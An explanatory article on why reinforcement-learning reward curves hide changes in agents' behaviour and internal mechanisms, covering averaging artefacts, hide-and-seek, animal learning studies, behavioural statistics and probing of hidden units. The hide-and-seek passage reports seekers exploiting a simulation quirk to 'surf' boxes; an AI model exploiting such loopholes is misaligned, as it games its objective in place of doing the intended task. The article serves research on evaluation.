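# How joint behavioural and neural analysis reveals what reward curves hide in reinforcement learning agents

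## What a reward curve records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft and to move simulated bodies. They mostly judge progress by the reward curve, a graph of the agent's average reward per episode against the amount of training.

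In joint behavioural and neural analysis, researchers also record what the agent does and how active the units in its neural network are while it acts. They do this at many points in training and relate the two records to each other. The approach comes from neuroscience, where animals cannot report what they have learned, so experimenters infer it from movements and recordings of neural activity.

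### The basic terms

A cleaning robot is the example throughout. The agent is the robot's control program. The environment is everything the program has to deal with, including the flat, the dirt, the furniture and the battery. At each time step, the program receives an observation, such as a camera image, and selects an action, such as driving forward or turning. It then receives a reward, say 1 for each patch of dirt removed. An episode runs from a full battery to an empty one.

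The policy is the rule that turns observations into action probabilities, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. For an image of an empty hallway, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to driving forward and 0.05 each to turning left and turning right.

The return is the total reward in an episode, so a robot that removes 40 patches earns a return of 40. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return

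G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a patch that the robot removes three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the agent's expected return. If the best policy would average 50 patches and this one averages 40, its regret is 10. In a fixed environment the best achievable return is constant, so a regret curve is the reward curve upside down and adds no information.

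A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training. Someone who kept the checkpoint from episode 5,000 can put that early version of the robot into a new flat months later and watch what it does.

Partial observability means that the current observation lacks some information relevant to choosing an action. The robot's camera shows only one room, so an image of the hallway does not show whether the kitchen is clean. A recurrent network compensates by carrying a vector of unit activity, the hidden state, from one time step to the next. It computes the new hidden state from the old one and the new observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and computes the action probabilities from hₜ. If the robot reliably skips a kitchen that it cleaned ten minutes ago, and nothing in view indicates that it did so, then the hidden state must hold some information about the earlier cleaning.

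A model-free agent has no explicit, built-in model for predicting its environment. A chess program that searches through future positions has such a model (the rules of chess), while a robot whose network only maps observations and memory to actions does not. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a second network, the critic, had predicted, and lowers it for those that turned out worse. It also limits the incentive to move any action's probability far from its old value, so that one batch of experience cannot change the policy drastically. "Model-free" describes what the designers put in. Whether training can still produce something that works like planning is an open question, which *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) examines in a simulated forager.

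### Two ways an average can mislead

Each point on a reward curve is an average over episodes, and often over tasks and several training runs as well. These runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the chance events of training.

Suppose the robot faces two equally frequent tasks, hard floors (A) and carpets (B), and suppose that its success rates change like this:

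| Training completed | Success on A | Success on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The reward curve stays flat at 0.5 even though the robot has learned to handle floors and lost its ability to handle carpets. A reader who saw only the curve could reasonably conclude that training had achieved nothing. Plotting one curve per task would easily reveal the change in this case, but only if someone had thought to separate floors from carpets, and the divisions that matter are not always so easy to guess.

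Averaging over seeds creates a different illusion by making sudden improvement look gradual. If five runs each jump from a success rate of 0 to 1 in a single step, at 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 episodes, their average rises through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1. With a little smoothing, this looks like steady improvement, although no agent ever had a success rate between 0 and 1. A careful reader might still detect the jumps if the plot shows the spread between runs. When two runs are at 1 and three are at 0, the standard deviation is 0.49, the largest possible for success rates with a mean of 0.4. Returns without fixed upper and lower limits have no such maximum, so this check doesn't work for them.

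Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a 2015 paper on how people learn categories, recounts William Estes's early warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, attribute much of the belief that laboratory animals learn slowly and gradually to averaging across animals and within sessions. They propose aligning the animals' curves at the point where each reaches a set level of performance before averaging them. Applied to the five runs above, this aligns the jumps, so the step reappears in the average.

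The underlying learning may sometimes be gradual. Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats and found that responding often started late and then rose relatively gradually. In one formula that fitted these data well, the strength of learning grows smoothly from the start, but the rat responds only once that strength passes a threshold. If that is right, even a single animal's curve misses the early part of learning.

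### The argument for measuring behaviour and mechanism

Better plotting helps with averages, but the case for joint analysis goes further than averages. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different behaviours earn the same return.
2. Many different internal mechanisms produce the same behaviour.
3. The differences that the return does not register can affect how the agent copes with new conditions and how quickly it learns later.
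4. So anyone who needs to predict those things has to measure both behaviour and mechanism.

Different behaviours can earn the same return. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents in a simple world with three hills at equal distances from the start, where each agent earned reward by climbing any hill. From 50 independent runs, they picked two with similar final returns. One agent behaved the same way in both runs, but the other two behaved differently from one run to the other.

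The standard example for the claim about mechanisms comes from animals. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds in the dark, left or right, by the tiny difference in arrival time between the two ears. In the owl, delay lines hold back the signal from one ear until it coincides with the signal from the other, and the place in the brain where the two meet indicates the direction. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) describes how gerbils use a different algorithm and a different circuit. The paper adds that a single pattern of neural activity can take part in two different behaviours, so recordings alone will not settle what an animal is doing either.

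Some differences that a reward curve leaves out rarely matter, such as whether a robot goes round a table clockwise or anticlockwise. But a second game from Omidshafiei and colleagues shows that equal returns can hide a large difference. Two agents each choose region A or region B. Both earn 1 per time step if at least one of them is in A, and nothing if both are in B. In one run, agent 0 might settle in A and agent 1 in B, while in another they settle the other way round. Both pairs earn the maximum. If agent 0 from the second run then plays with agent 1 from the first, both go to B and earn nothing unless one of them adapts to its new partner.

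The designer of a cleaning robot can judge its policies by return alone if the conditions of use exactly match the conditions of training and the reward covers everything she cares about. In that case, if two policies remove the same amount of dirt, she has no need to examine their internal workings.

But conditions usually change. If the charger stood beside a window in every training flat, a policy that steers towards chargers and one that steers towards windows earn identical returns in training. Their returns would differ in a flat with the charger in a cupboard. The designer can test her robot in new flats and plot the return there too. Such held-out tests catch many problems and take less work than analysing a network, but she has to know which changes to try, and there are far too many to try them all. If she finds out that the robot's steering depends on windows, she knows to build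 a test flat with the charger away from any window.

The argument therefore supports measuring behaviour and mechanism when the agent will meet situations that training did not cover or when someone intends to train it further, but not in every case.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known case of agents changing strategy while the reward curve shows little sign of it comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, ramps and fixed walls. Each episode lasted 240 time steps. During the first 40%, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. After that, the hiders received 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite.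 The only other reward signal was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching a box.

The agents were recurrent networks trained with PPO. The game was partially observable, so an agent received no information about objects behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of it. Six strategies appeared in turn. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Within another 10 million, the hiders had responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

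After 380 million episodes in total, when the team expected no further strategies, the seekers started climbing a locked ramp onto a box and "surfing" the box to the shelter. This worked because a quirk of the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on, without touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

The reward curve is a poor guide to changes in behaviour because the game makes the two teams' rewards cancel out at every scored step. Leaving aside the penalty for straying, the average over both teams is therefore zero for beginners and experts alike, and one team's curve shows only which side is currently doing better. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the curve as smooth despite substantial changes in behaviour, and Baker and colleagues note that a new skill need not move a team's reward in the expected direction.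 For example, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence against surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

Baker and colleagues identified the strategies by watching the agents and measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the agents had locked by the end of the preparation period. They acknowledged that such measures are limited, since the distance a box moves does not show where it went. They also considered rating systems such as Elo, which rank players by their results against each other. A rising rating shows that play is improving, but not whether the agents have found a new strategy or refined an existing one.

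Omidshafiei and colleagues later checked whether the six human-labelled stages were partly subjective. They applied an automatic clustering method to behaviour from the published checkpoints, without using rewards or the networks' internal states. The resulting clusters closely matched the human labels.

Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each stage on separate tasks. Memory, as measured by navigation tasks, improved with training. Skill at manipulating objects was unrelated to the agents' stage, and performance at object counting seemed to come and go. The counting test was close to neural analysis, because the team froze the policy and trained a classifier on its hidden state to predict how many of six boxes had disappeared to each side behind a wall. The three abilities therefore developed differently, although the game gave a single reward.

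Hide-and-seek is an extreme case because reward is less informative in a competitive game than for an agent working alone. The hill-climbing runs show that agents with equal return can differ even without competition, but they compare finished agents and do not follow one agent through changes that its reward curve hides.

### The precedent in animal psychology

Animal psychologists had found a gap between performance and knowledge by 1930. That year, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of rats ran a maze every day for more than two weeks. The first group always found food at the end and soon learned to run straight there. The second never found food and wandered. The third found no food for the first ten days and wandered like the second. On day 11 the experimenters put food at the end for the third group, and by the next day these rats were doing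 as well as the first group.

The speed of the change is evidence that these rats had been learning the maze during the first ten days, even though a graph of their performance over that period would have suggested that they were learning nothing. Rats with no knowledge of the maze should have needed about as long as the first group had needed at the beginning. Psychologists call this latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. In a later experiment, in 1949, John Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze for 30 minutes without food. When he then put food in one arm, they learned to choose that arm much faster than rats that had never explored the maze.

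These maze results show that the rats had learned something useful, but not what form that knowledge took. They are often taken as proof that rats carry a map in their heads, and Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" is often taken as the moment when psychology turned from behaviour to mental representation. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the article. The maze results hold whether or not Delmore is right.

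The parallel with artificial agents is also limited, because a rat explores a maze and evidently learns even without food, while a network that learns only from reward has almost nothing to learn from when every reward is zero. The network could acquire latent knowledge while learning to earn some other reward, or through an auxiliary objective, which is an extra training target such as predicting its own position.

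Neuroscientists can now observe the brain during this kind of learning, but by the 2010s some worried that enthusiasm for the new instruments was leading their colleagues to neglect behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that behavioural work provides understanding, while interventions on the brain test causes. They wanted careful behavioural experiments to come first in most cases, because otherwise researchers don't know what their study of the circuit is supposed to explain. They repeated a comparison by the vision scientist David Marr, who likened studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone.

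Their most relevant example for anyone who analyses artificial networks is a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running three classic video games. They could record from every transistor and disable any of them, and engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked, but the methods did not come close to recovering its basic design. Krakauer and colleagues blame the lack of any hypothesis about behaviour, noting that the "behaviour" in the study was ten seconds of a game with nobody playing. Researchers have the same complete access to an artificial agent, and the chip study suggests that access alone won't be enough to understand it.

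For *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Every day they included 20 trials without reward or punishment to test what the mice knew. In those trials the mice told the tones apart long before they did so reliably in ordinary trials. Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest that performance lagged in ordinary trials because, when water is available, over-motivation and exploration produce errors that have little to do with what the mice know.

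The team then imaged the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and found a signal related to expected reward that emerged within tens of trials. Next, they silenced the cortex in 90% of the ordinary trials but left it working in the test trials. Eight mice treated this way did worse in the tests than eight controls, which suggests that the silencing had impaired their learning and not just their performance. In four other mice, the team silenced the cortex only after the animals had mastered the task, and found no effect. The mice had come to depend less on the auditory cortex as they became experts, a change that their success rate alone would not have revealed.

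Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, qualifies the advice of Krakauer and colleagues to start from behaviour. He replies that most behaviours have no formal theory to guide an experiment, so the advice leaves open which ones to study. He would rather have objective measures of outcome, such as survival, together with tests under unexpected conditions. A reward curve is an objective measure of outcome, but his own example, a study of prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, shows how much depends on the choice of test. Voles that lacked the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone with a role in social bonding, at first seemed to prefer their partners as much as normal voles did when tested after five days of living together. After only six hours, normal voles showed a preference and the altered ones did not. Only about half of the pups born to altered mothers survived, compared with nearly all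 of those born to normal mothers.

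## Measuring behaviour separately from reward

A behavioural measure is a statistic that an analyst computes from an agent's trajectories without using reward. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of the situations the agent was in and the actions it took during an episode. For a cleaning robot, behavioural measures could include the distance it drives in an hour and the share of its time it spends in the kitchen.

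Both of these are natural statistics, which describe what the agent does in its usual environment. In a behavioural test, an experimenter builds a situation where the agent's action shows whether it can use a given piece of knowledge. The situation might be a flat with the charger away from any window, or a position in the board game Hex where the right move depends on a particular pattern. Natural statistics can be collected without guessing what the agent knows, but if the charger is always by a window, they cannot show which of the two the robot steers by.

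### Occupancy entropy

Occupancy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over space. The analyst divides the area into cells, counts the time steps the agent spends in each, and divides by the total to get the proportions pᵢ. The entropy, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A robot moves around a flat with four rooms, each treated as a cell. If it spends a quarter of its time in each room, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four cells. If it spends half its time in the hallway, a quarter in the kitchen and an eighth in each of the other two rooms, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If it never leaves the hallway, the entropy is 0.

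Occupancy entropy depends on the size of the cells and the length of the recording, so an analyst comparing checkpoints must keep both the same. It does not depend on the order of the visits, so a robot that patrols the four rooms in a fixed circuit and one that picks its next room at random can both have an entropy of 2 bits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore tracked occupancy entropy alongside other measures, such as how far their simulated forager travelled from its starting point.

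### Segmenting movement

Movement segmentation divides a track into stretches of similar movement, such as searching and travelling. Ecologists use it on animals with GPS tags, often with a hidden Markov model. (The "hidden" states of this model are unobserved modes of behaviour and have nothing to do with the hidden state of a network.) It works like this:

1. Record the position at regular intervals. Compute the step length, which is the distance between successive positions, and the turning angle, which is the change of direction between successive steps. A robot that drives one metre east and then one metre north has made two steps of one metre with a turn of 90 degrees.
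2. Choose a number of states, say two. Each state has its own distribution of step lengths and turning angles, and a fixed probability of giving way to the other at each step.
3. Fit these distributions and probabilities so that the recorded track becomes as likely as possible.
4. Compute the most likely sequence of states for the track.
5. Look at the fitted distributions and give the states names.

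In *Acoustic evaluation of behavioral states predicted from GPS tracking*, Hurme, Gurarie and colleagues (2019) fitted two states to the flights of fish-eating bats. In the first, which they called foraging, steps averaged 46.7 metres and the bats turned in all directions. In the second, which they called commuting, steps averaged 83.6 metres and the flight was nearly straight. A foraging bat had a 3.9% chance of switching to commuting at each step, which implies an average foraging bout of about 26 steps. The names were the team's interpretation, so they checked them against recordings of the bats' sonar.

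The same approach works on artificial agents. Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied a related method for animal tracks, from *Identifying latent behavioural states in animal movement with M4* (Cullen, Poli and colleagues, 2022), to their forager. This agent has to find food and water while avoiding predators. From its step lengths and turning angles in windows of seven time steps, they identified short-, medium- and long-range movement states. The short-range state tended to occur near food. The medium-range state often coincided with predators, and the team interpreted it as evasion or scanning.

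### Regressing choices on past experience

Logistic regression estimates how well each part of an agent's past experience predicts its next choice. *Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex*, a study of mice choosing between left and right, uses a typical version. If P is the probability that the mouse goes left on trial t, the model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢᴿ Rₜ₋ᵢ + Σ βᵢᵁ Uₜ₋ᵢ

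where both sums run over the last ten trials. R is 1 if the mouse went left on that trial and got a reward, −1 if it went right and got a reward, and 0 if it got none. U does the same for unrewarded choices. Past rewards enter the formula as events in the mouse's experience, and the coefficients describe its strategy without grading it.

The left side of the formula is the logarithm of the odds, so raising a predictor by one unit multiplies the odds of going left by e^β, the odds ratio. Suppose the coefficient for a reward on the previous trial is 0.7, and nothing else affects the choice. After a reward on the right (R = −1), the odds of going left are e^−0.7, or about 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. After a reward on the left (R = 1), they are e^0.7, or about 2, which is a probability of 67%. The odds differ by a factor of about 4, not 2, because R has changed by two units. Interpreting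 a published coefficient therefore requires knowing how the predictor was coded.

*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* uses a regression because mice that perform similarly might still weigh the evidence differently. The regression revealed a common strategy across animals and laboratories, which success rates alone could not have established. To follow learning, *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* refits a regression in each successive block of 200 trials. The equivalent for an artificial agent is to refit it at each checkpoint. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used this kind of regression to study which food patches their forager chose to revisit.

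A regression coefficient is evidence that a variable predicts behaviour, not that it causes it. If a robot tends to find the most dirt in the rooms it visited longest ago, the effects of dirt and of time since the last visit will be hard to separate by regression.

### Learned clusters: MOHBA

All these tools require the analyst to decide beforehand which features matter. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried to leave more of that decision to a neural network. Their Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), which produced the hide-and-seek clusters described earlier, uses only the recorded states and actions of a group of agents.

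An encoder network compresses each trajectory into one short vector for the group's joint behaviour and another for each agent's own behaviour. The vectors have only four or eight numbers each. A second network then has to predict every agent's actions from the current state and that agent's vector, which it can do well only if the vector captures what was distinctive about the trajectory. Training maximises

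J = E[Σ log π(aⁱ | s, zⁱ)] − β(D_local + D_joint)

Here π(aⁱ | s, zⁱ) is the probability that the second network gives to agent i's actual action aⁱ in state s, given the agent's vector zⁱ. D_local measures how far the agents' vectors depart from what the joint vector predicts, so penalising it keeps the two levels consistent. D_joint measures how far the joint vector departs from a mixture of eight bell-shaped clusters, so penalising it encourages similar trajectories to group together. The constant β sets the weight of both penalties.

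For the three-hill world, the team saved 25,000 trajectories, one every 200 steps in each of the 50 training runs. One joint cluster contained early trajectories in which no agent had settled on a hill. Other clusters corresponded to particular combinations of hills.

The game with regions A and B was a harder test. Each agent could favour A or B, which allows four combinations. MOHBA produced three main joint clusters, matching the three combinations that earn reward. In one training run, the pair settled on one combination. In another, they alternated between two clusters, and the individual vectors showed that agent 0 was consistent while agent 1 kept changing its preference. Since all three combinations earn the same reward, a pair can switch between them without any lasting change in return.

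The team compared MOHBA with a simpler version that had no separate vectors for individual agents. In the hill world, MOHBA's error in predicting actions was 1.3, compared with 6.9 for the simpler version. But the simpler version grouped similar trajectories almost as tightly, so the separate vectors help mainly with describing what each agent did.

The hide-and-seek result is weaker evidence than it may seem. It covered four of the six stages, with 100 trajectories from one checkpoint for each. Four checkpoints taken far apart in training could form four clusters even if behaviour had changed smoothly between them. Unexpectedly, the clusters for shelter building and the later defence against ramps were slightly closer together than those for ramp use and ramp defence, which were consecutive stages. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that the seekers could not easily find the hiders during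 either shelter building or ramp defence.

### Mice and agents in the same arena

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice and artificial agents that were about equally successful at the same task. Eight thirsty mice had to cross a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them when it got close. The team trained its main agent, TDMPC-2, in a simulation of the arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff of air. TDMPC-2 is model-based, which means it learns to predict its environment and plans a few steps ahead.

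| Measure | Mice | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Trajectories that mostly followed a wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Trajectories with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of an episode, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 |

The success rates were close, but the agent headed straight for the goal, while the mice kept to the walls and often paused before setting out. Agents trained with two model-free algorithms also developed the direct, incautious style after enough training.

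Han and colleagues describe the agent as lacking an instinct for self-preservation, but the reward may be enough to explain its behaviour. With their discount factor of 0.995, seven extra steps reduce the reward's discounted value by only about 3%, yet an agent trained to maximise return will avoid even that loss unless waiting makes capture less likely. The mice had evolved habits and a fear of predators that the simulated reward did not include.

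The team then changed the training by multiplying the penalty for remembered captures by 200 and lowering the estimated value of situations in which the choice of action mattered greatly. The overlap between the places the agent and the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%, and the agent now waited in about 32% of trajectories. It still used the centre of the arena more than the mice did. The overlap figure covers only whether both went to a place, not how often or in what way, so on its own it would overstate how much the agent resembled the mice.

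Han and colleagues drew their maps from the best checkpoint, because an average over several runs could suggest broad exploration that no single agent carried out. As a result, the maps do not show how much agents differ from run to run.

### Missing structure and inventing it

The main weakness of all these tools is that the analyst chooses what to measure. If Han and colleagues had recorded only success and episode length, they would have known that the mice were slower but not that the mice were following the walls.

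A summary can also hide variation in the data. *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* points out that a single regression assumes a mouse behaves the same way throughout a session. One expert mouse's performance varied from block to block far more than a constant strategy would predict, so the fitted coefficients could be an average of several strategies that doesn't match any of them.

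The opposite error is to find structure that isn't there. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated animals with exactly two states and then let a standard formula choose the number. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = −2 log L + p log T

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, p the number of parameters and T the number of observations. The model with the lowest value wins, so an extra state has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. When the simulated data met all the model's assumptions, the formula chose two states in every one of 100 data sets. When the team added large errors to just 0.5% of the observations, it chose three states in 70 of the 100. When the time spent in one state followed a different distribution from the one the model assumes, it chose three every time.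 The extra states absorbed whatever the model had left out.

Real animal tracks violate several of the model's assumptions at once, so Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule for choosing the number of states will work reliably. They advise using such formulas as guidance, along with knowledge of the animal and checks on how the model fails. *Detecting disease progression from animal movement using hidden Markov models* (2025) followed that advice with oryx, a kind of antelope. A model with five states produced implausibly long infections, and one with three could not separate large movements from small ones, so the team chose four.

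Even with a sensible number of states, a hidden Markov model may infer states that don't match what the animal is doing. Larue, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring behavioural states from tracking data with hidden Markov models*, fitted camera collars to 81 caribou and compared the inferred states with short video clips. The match ranged from 73.6%, for two states and positions every 20 minutes, to 40.5%, for three states and positions every two hours. These figures probably understate what the method can do, because the team deliberately used a simple model and a ten-second clip shows little about the next two hours. But the states also changed when the team refitted the model to the same tracks at a different interval, by 46% on average for three states. Researchers can record every time step of a simulated agent, which removes the gaps, but they still need to choose a time scale.

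### Remedies

The first precaution is to fix the measures, thresholds and number of states before looking at the results. An analyst who compares two identical agents on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference (1 − 0.95²⁰). She can still explore one set of training runs freely, write down the measures that seem useful, and then compute them on new runs. Collecting new data is much easier with simulated agents than with wild animals such as caribou.

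Held-out environments, which the agent never met in training, help separate what it picks up during an episode from what it learned in training. A robot that returns directly to the kitchen in a familiar flat may have learned that flat's layout during training. If it does so in a new flat after one visit, with its weights frozen, it must have picked up the information during the episode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran all their behavioural analyses in new arenas with the agents' weights frozen.

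Requiring several measures to agree also helps. Bennison, Bearhop and colleagues (2018), in *Search and foraging behaviors from movement data*, found that a hidden Markov model and two clustering methods all pointed to three states in the tracks of gannets, a kind of seabird. Such agreement makes the states less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm. It is weaker evidence than agreement with video or sound, though, because methods that use the same tracks can miss the same things.

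### What behaviour alone cannot decide

Suppose two robots must find their way back to a charger at the end of a long corridor. One tracks the distance it has driven, and the other counts the doors it has passed. If every test corridor has a door every two metres, the robots take the same action at every step. Their entropy, movement states, regression coefficients and returns are therefore identical.

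A corridor with unevenly spaced doors would distinguish a robot that tracks distance from one that counts doors. But however many corridors an experimenter builds, two other mechanisms could behave alike in all of them. Recordings of the hidden units offer another way to tell the two robots apart, because some pattern of activity should change with every metre in the robot that tracks distance and only at doors in the one that counts them.

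The closest example among trained agents comes from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who trained some foragers with an auxiliary objective of predicting their own position and others without it. The two groups' movement patterns looked much the same, although the foragers without the objective earned less in large arenas. Their hidden activity differed sharply. A linear decoder could read the agent's position from it at better than chance only in the foragers trained with the objective.

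## Reading the activity of hidden units

A probe, such as the decoder that read the foragers' positions, is a small model that predicts a chosen variable from a network's hidden activity. The analyst freezes the agent's weights before fitting the probe, so the probe can use only information that the hidden activity already contains. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each unit's activity by a fixed weight and add up the results.

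### From recording to score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the cleaning robot keeps track of how far along a corridor it is. She would proceed like this:

1. Run the robot for many episodes. At each time step, save the hidden state hₜ and the true position yₜ, which the simulator supplies even if the robot never observes it.
2. Set some episodes aside for testing.
3. On the remaining episodes, find the weights w and the constant b that minimise Σ (yₜ − w·hₜ − b)² + λ‖w‖².
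4. Use these weights to predict the position in the test episodes, and measure the error.

Step 3 is ridge regression. Its first term is the squared error, and its second penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. If H is a matrix with one hidden state per row, and both the activities and the positions have a mean of zero, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

With a single unit, this reduces to w = Σhy / (Σh² + λ). Suppose the unit's activity is −1, 0 and 1 when the robot is at −2, 0 and 2 metres from the middle of the corridor. With λ = 0.5, the weight is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. In a test episode, the activity at the same three places is −1.1, 0.1 and 1, so the probe predicts −1.76, 0.16 and 1.6 metres. Its root-mean-square error is 0.28 metres, compared with 1.63 for always guessing the middle. Another common score, R², is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided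 by the total squared error from always guessing the mean, which here is 1 − 0.24/8 = 0.97. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the mean.

The penalty made this probe slightly worse, because a weight of 2 would have been more accurate, but a penalty helps when many units have overlapping activity. If two units were always equally active in the training episodes, weights of 1,000 and −998 would fit as well as weights of 1 and 1. But with the large weights, a difference of 0.01 between the units in a new episode would shift the prediction by about 10 metres.

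Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge regression on the activity of their forager's 512 hidden units to predict the distance and direction from the agent's current position to its position some steps earlier or later. They compared the prediction error with that of a guess based on the average displacement.

### Baselines and control tasks

A probe's high score may have little to do with what the agent learned. If the wallpaper changes colour along the corridor, for example, a probe could read the position directly from the camera image. The analyst can check this by fitting the same probe to the raw observations. For a recurrent agent, these should include past observations as well as the current one, because the hidden state combines them.

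She should also fit the probe to an untrained network of the same design. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes recent observations into its hidden state, so a probe can often recover recent events from it. If the probe scores 0.80 on the robot's trained network and 0.75 on an untrained one, training has added little to what the probe can recover.

Even then, a powerful probe might learn the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Their probes had to name each word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence.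 Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

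The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). For the robot, an equivalent control would replace the labels "kitchen" and "not kitchen" with a random label for each square metre of floor.

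Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, adapted the idea to an agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The agent was a version of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through future moves. For each of nine patterns that human players learn, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained a linear probe on every layer, counting the raw board as layer 0. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the geometry that matters in Hex. A linear probe on the raw board should do equally well either way, since it ignores which cells are neighbours. Any selectivity in later layers must therefore come from the network's processing of the real geometry.

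The best control depends on which shortcut the analyst suspects a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat it in all 50 cases. An agent's time step can provide a similar shortcut. For example, a robot's battery level is easy to guess from the time since it last charged.

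*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing networks, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had questioned this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They pointed out that processing an input can never add information about a variable. The best probe for measuring how much information a representation holds is therefore the most accurate one, however complex, and the original sentence always holds at least as much information as the representation. They concluded that researchers who mean something else, such as how easily a probe can extract the information, need to define it.

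Linear extraction matters in practice because, in many agents, the layer that computes the action probabilities starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden units, just as a linear probe does. If a linear probe can read the robot's position, that layer could read it too. But a network may encode information without using it, which is why Lovering and colleagues added behavioural tests. Researchers can also use interventions to test whether the network uses the information.

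### Signals that drift together

Any recording over time can contain false correlations, and baselines do not protect against them. In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of the neurons he analysed in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. His study was a satire on a common error, as The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains. Two unrelated signals that both change slowly will often appear related, because each contains only a few independent movements. If a unit's activity rises once during an episode and the robot's battery falls once, the two will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Standard significance tests treat a thousand time steps as a thousand independent observations, so they will make the relationship appear almost certain.

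A standard regression test can find a significant relationship between slowly drifting neural activity and behaviour even when the two are unrelated. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020), Kenneth Harris simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and generated a behavioural variable independently. The test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

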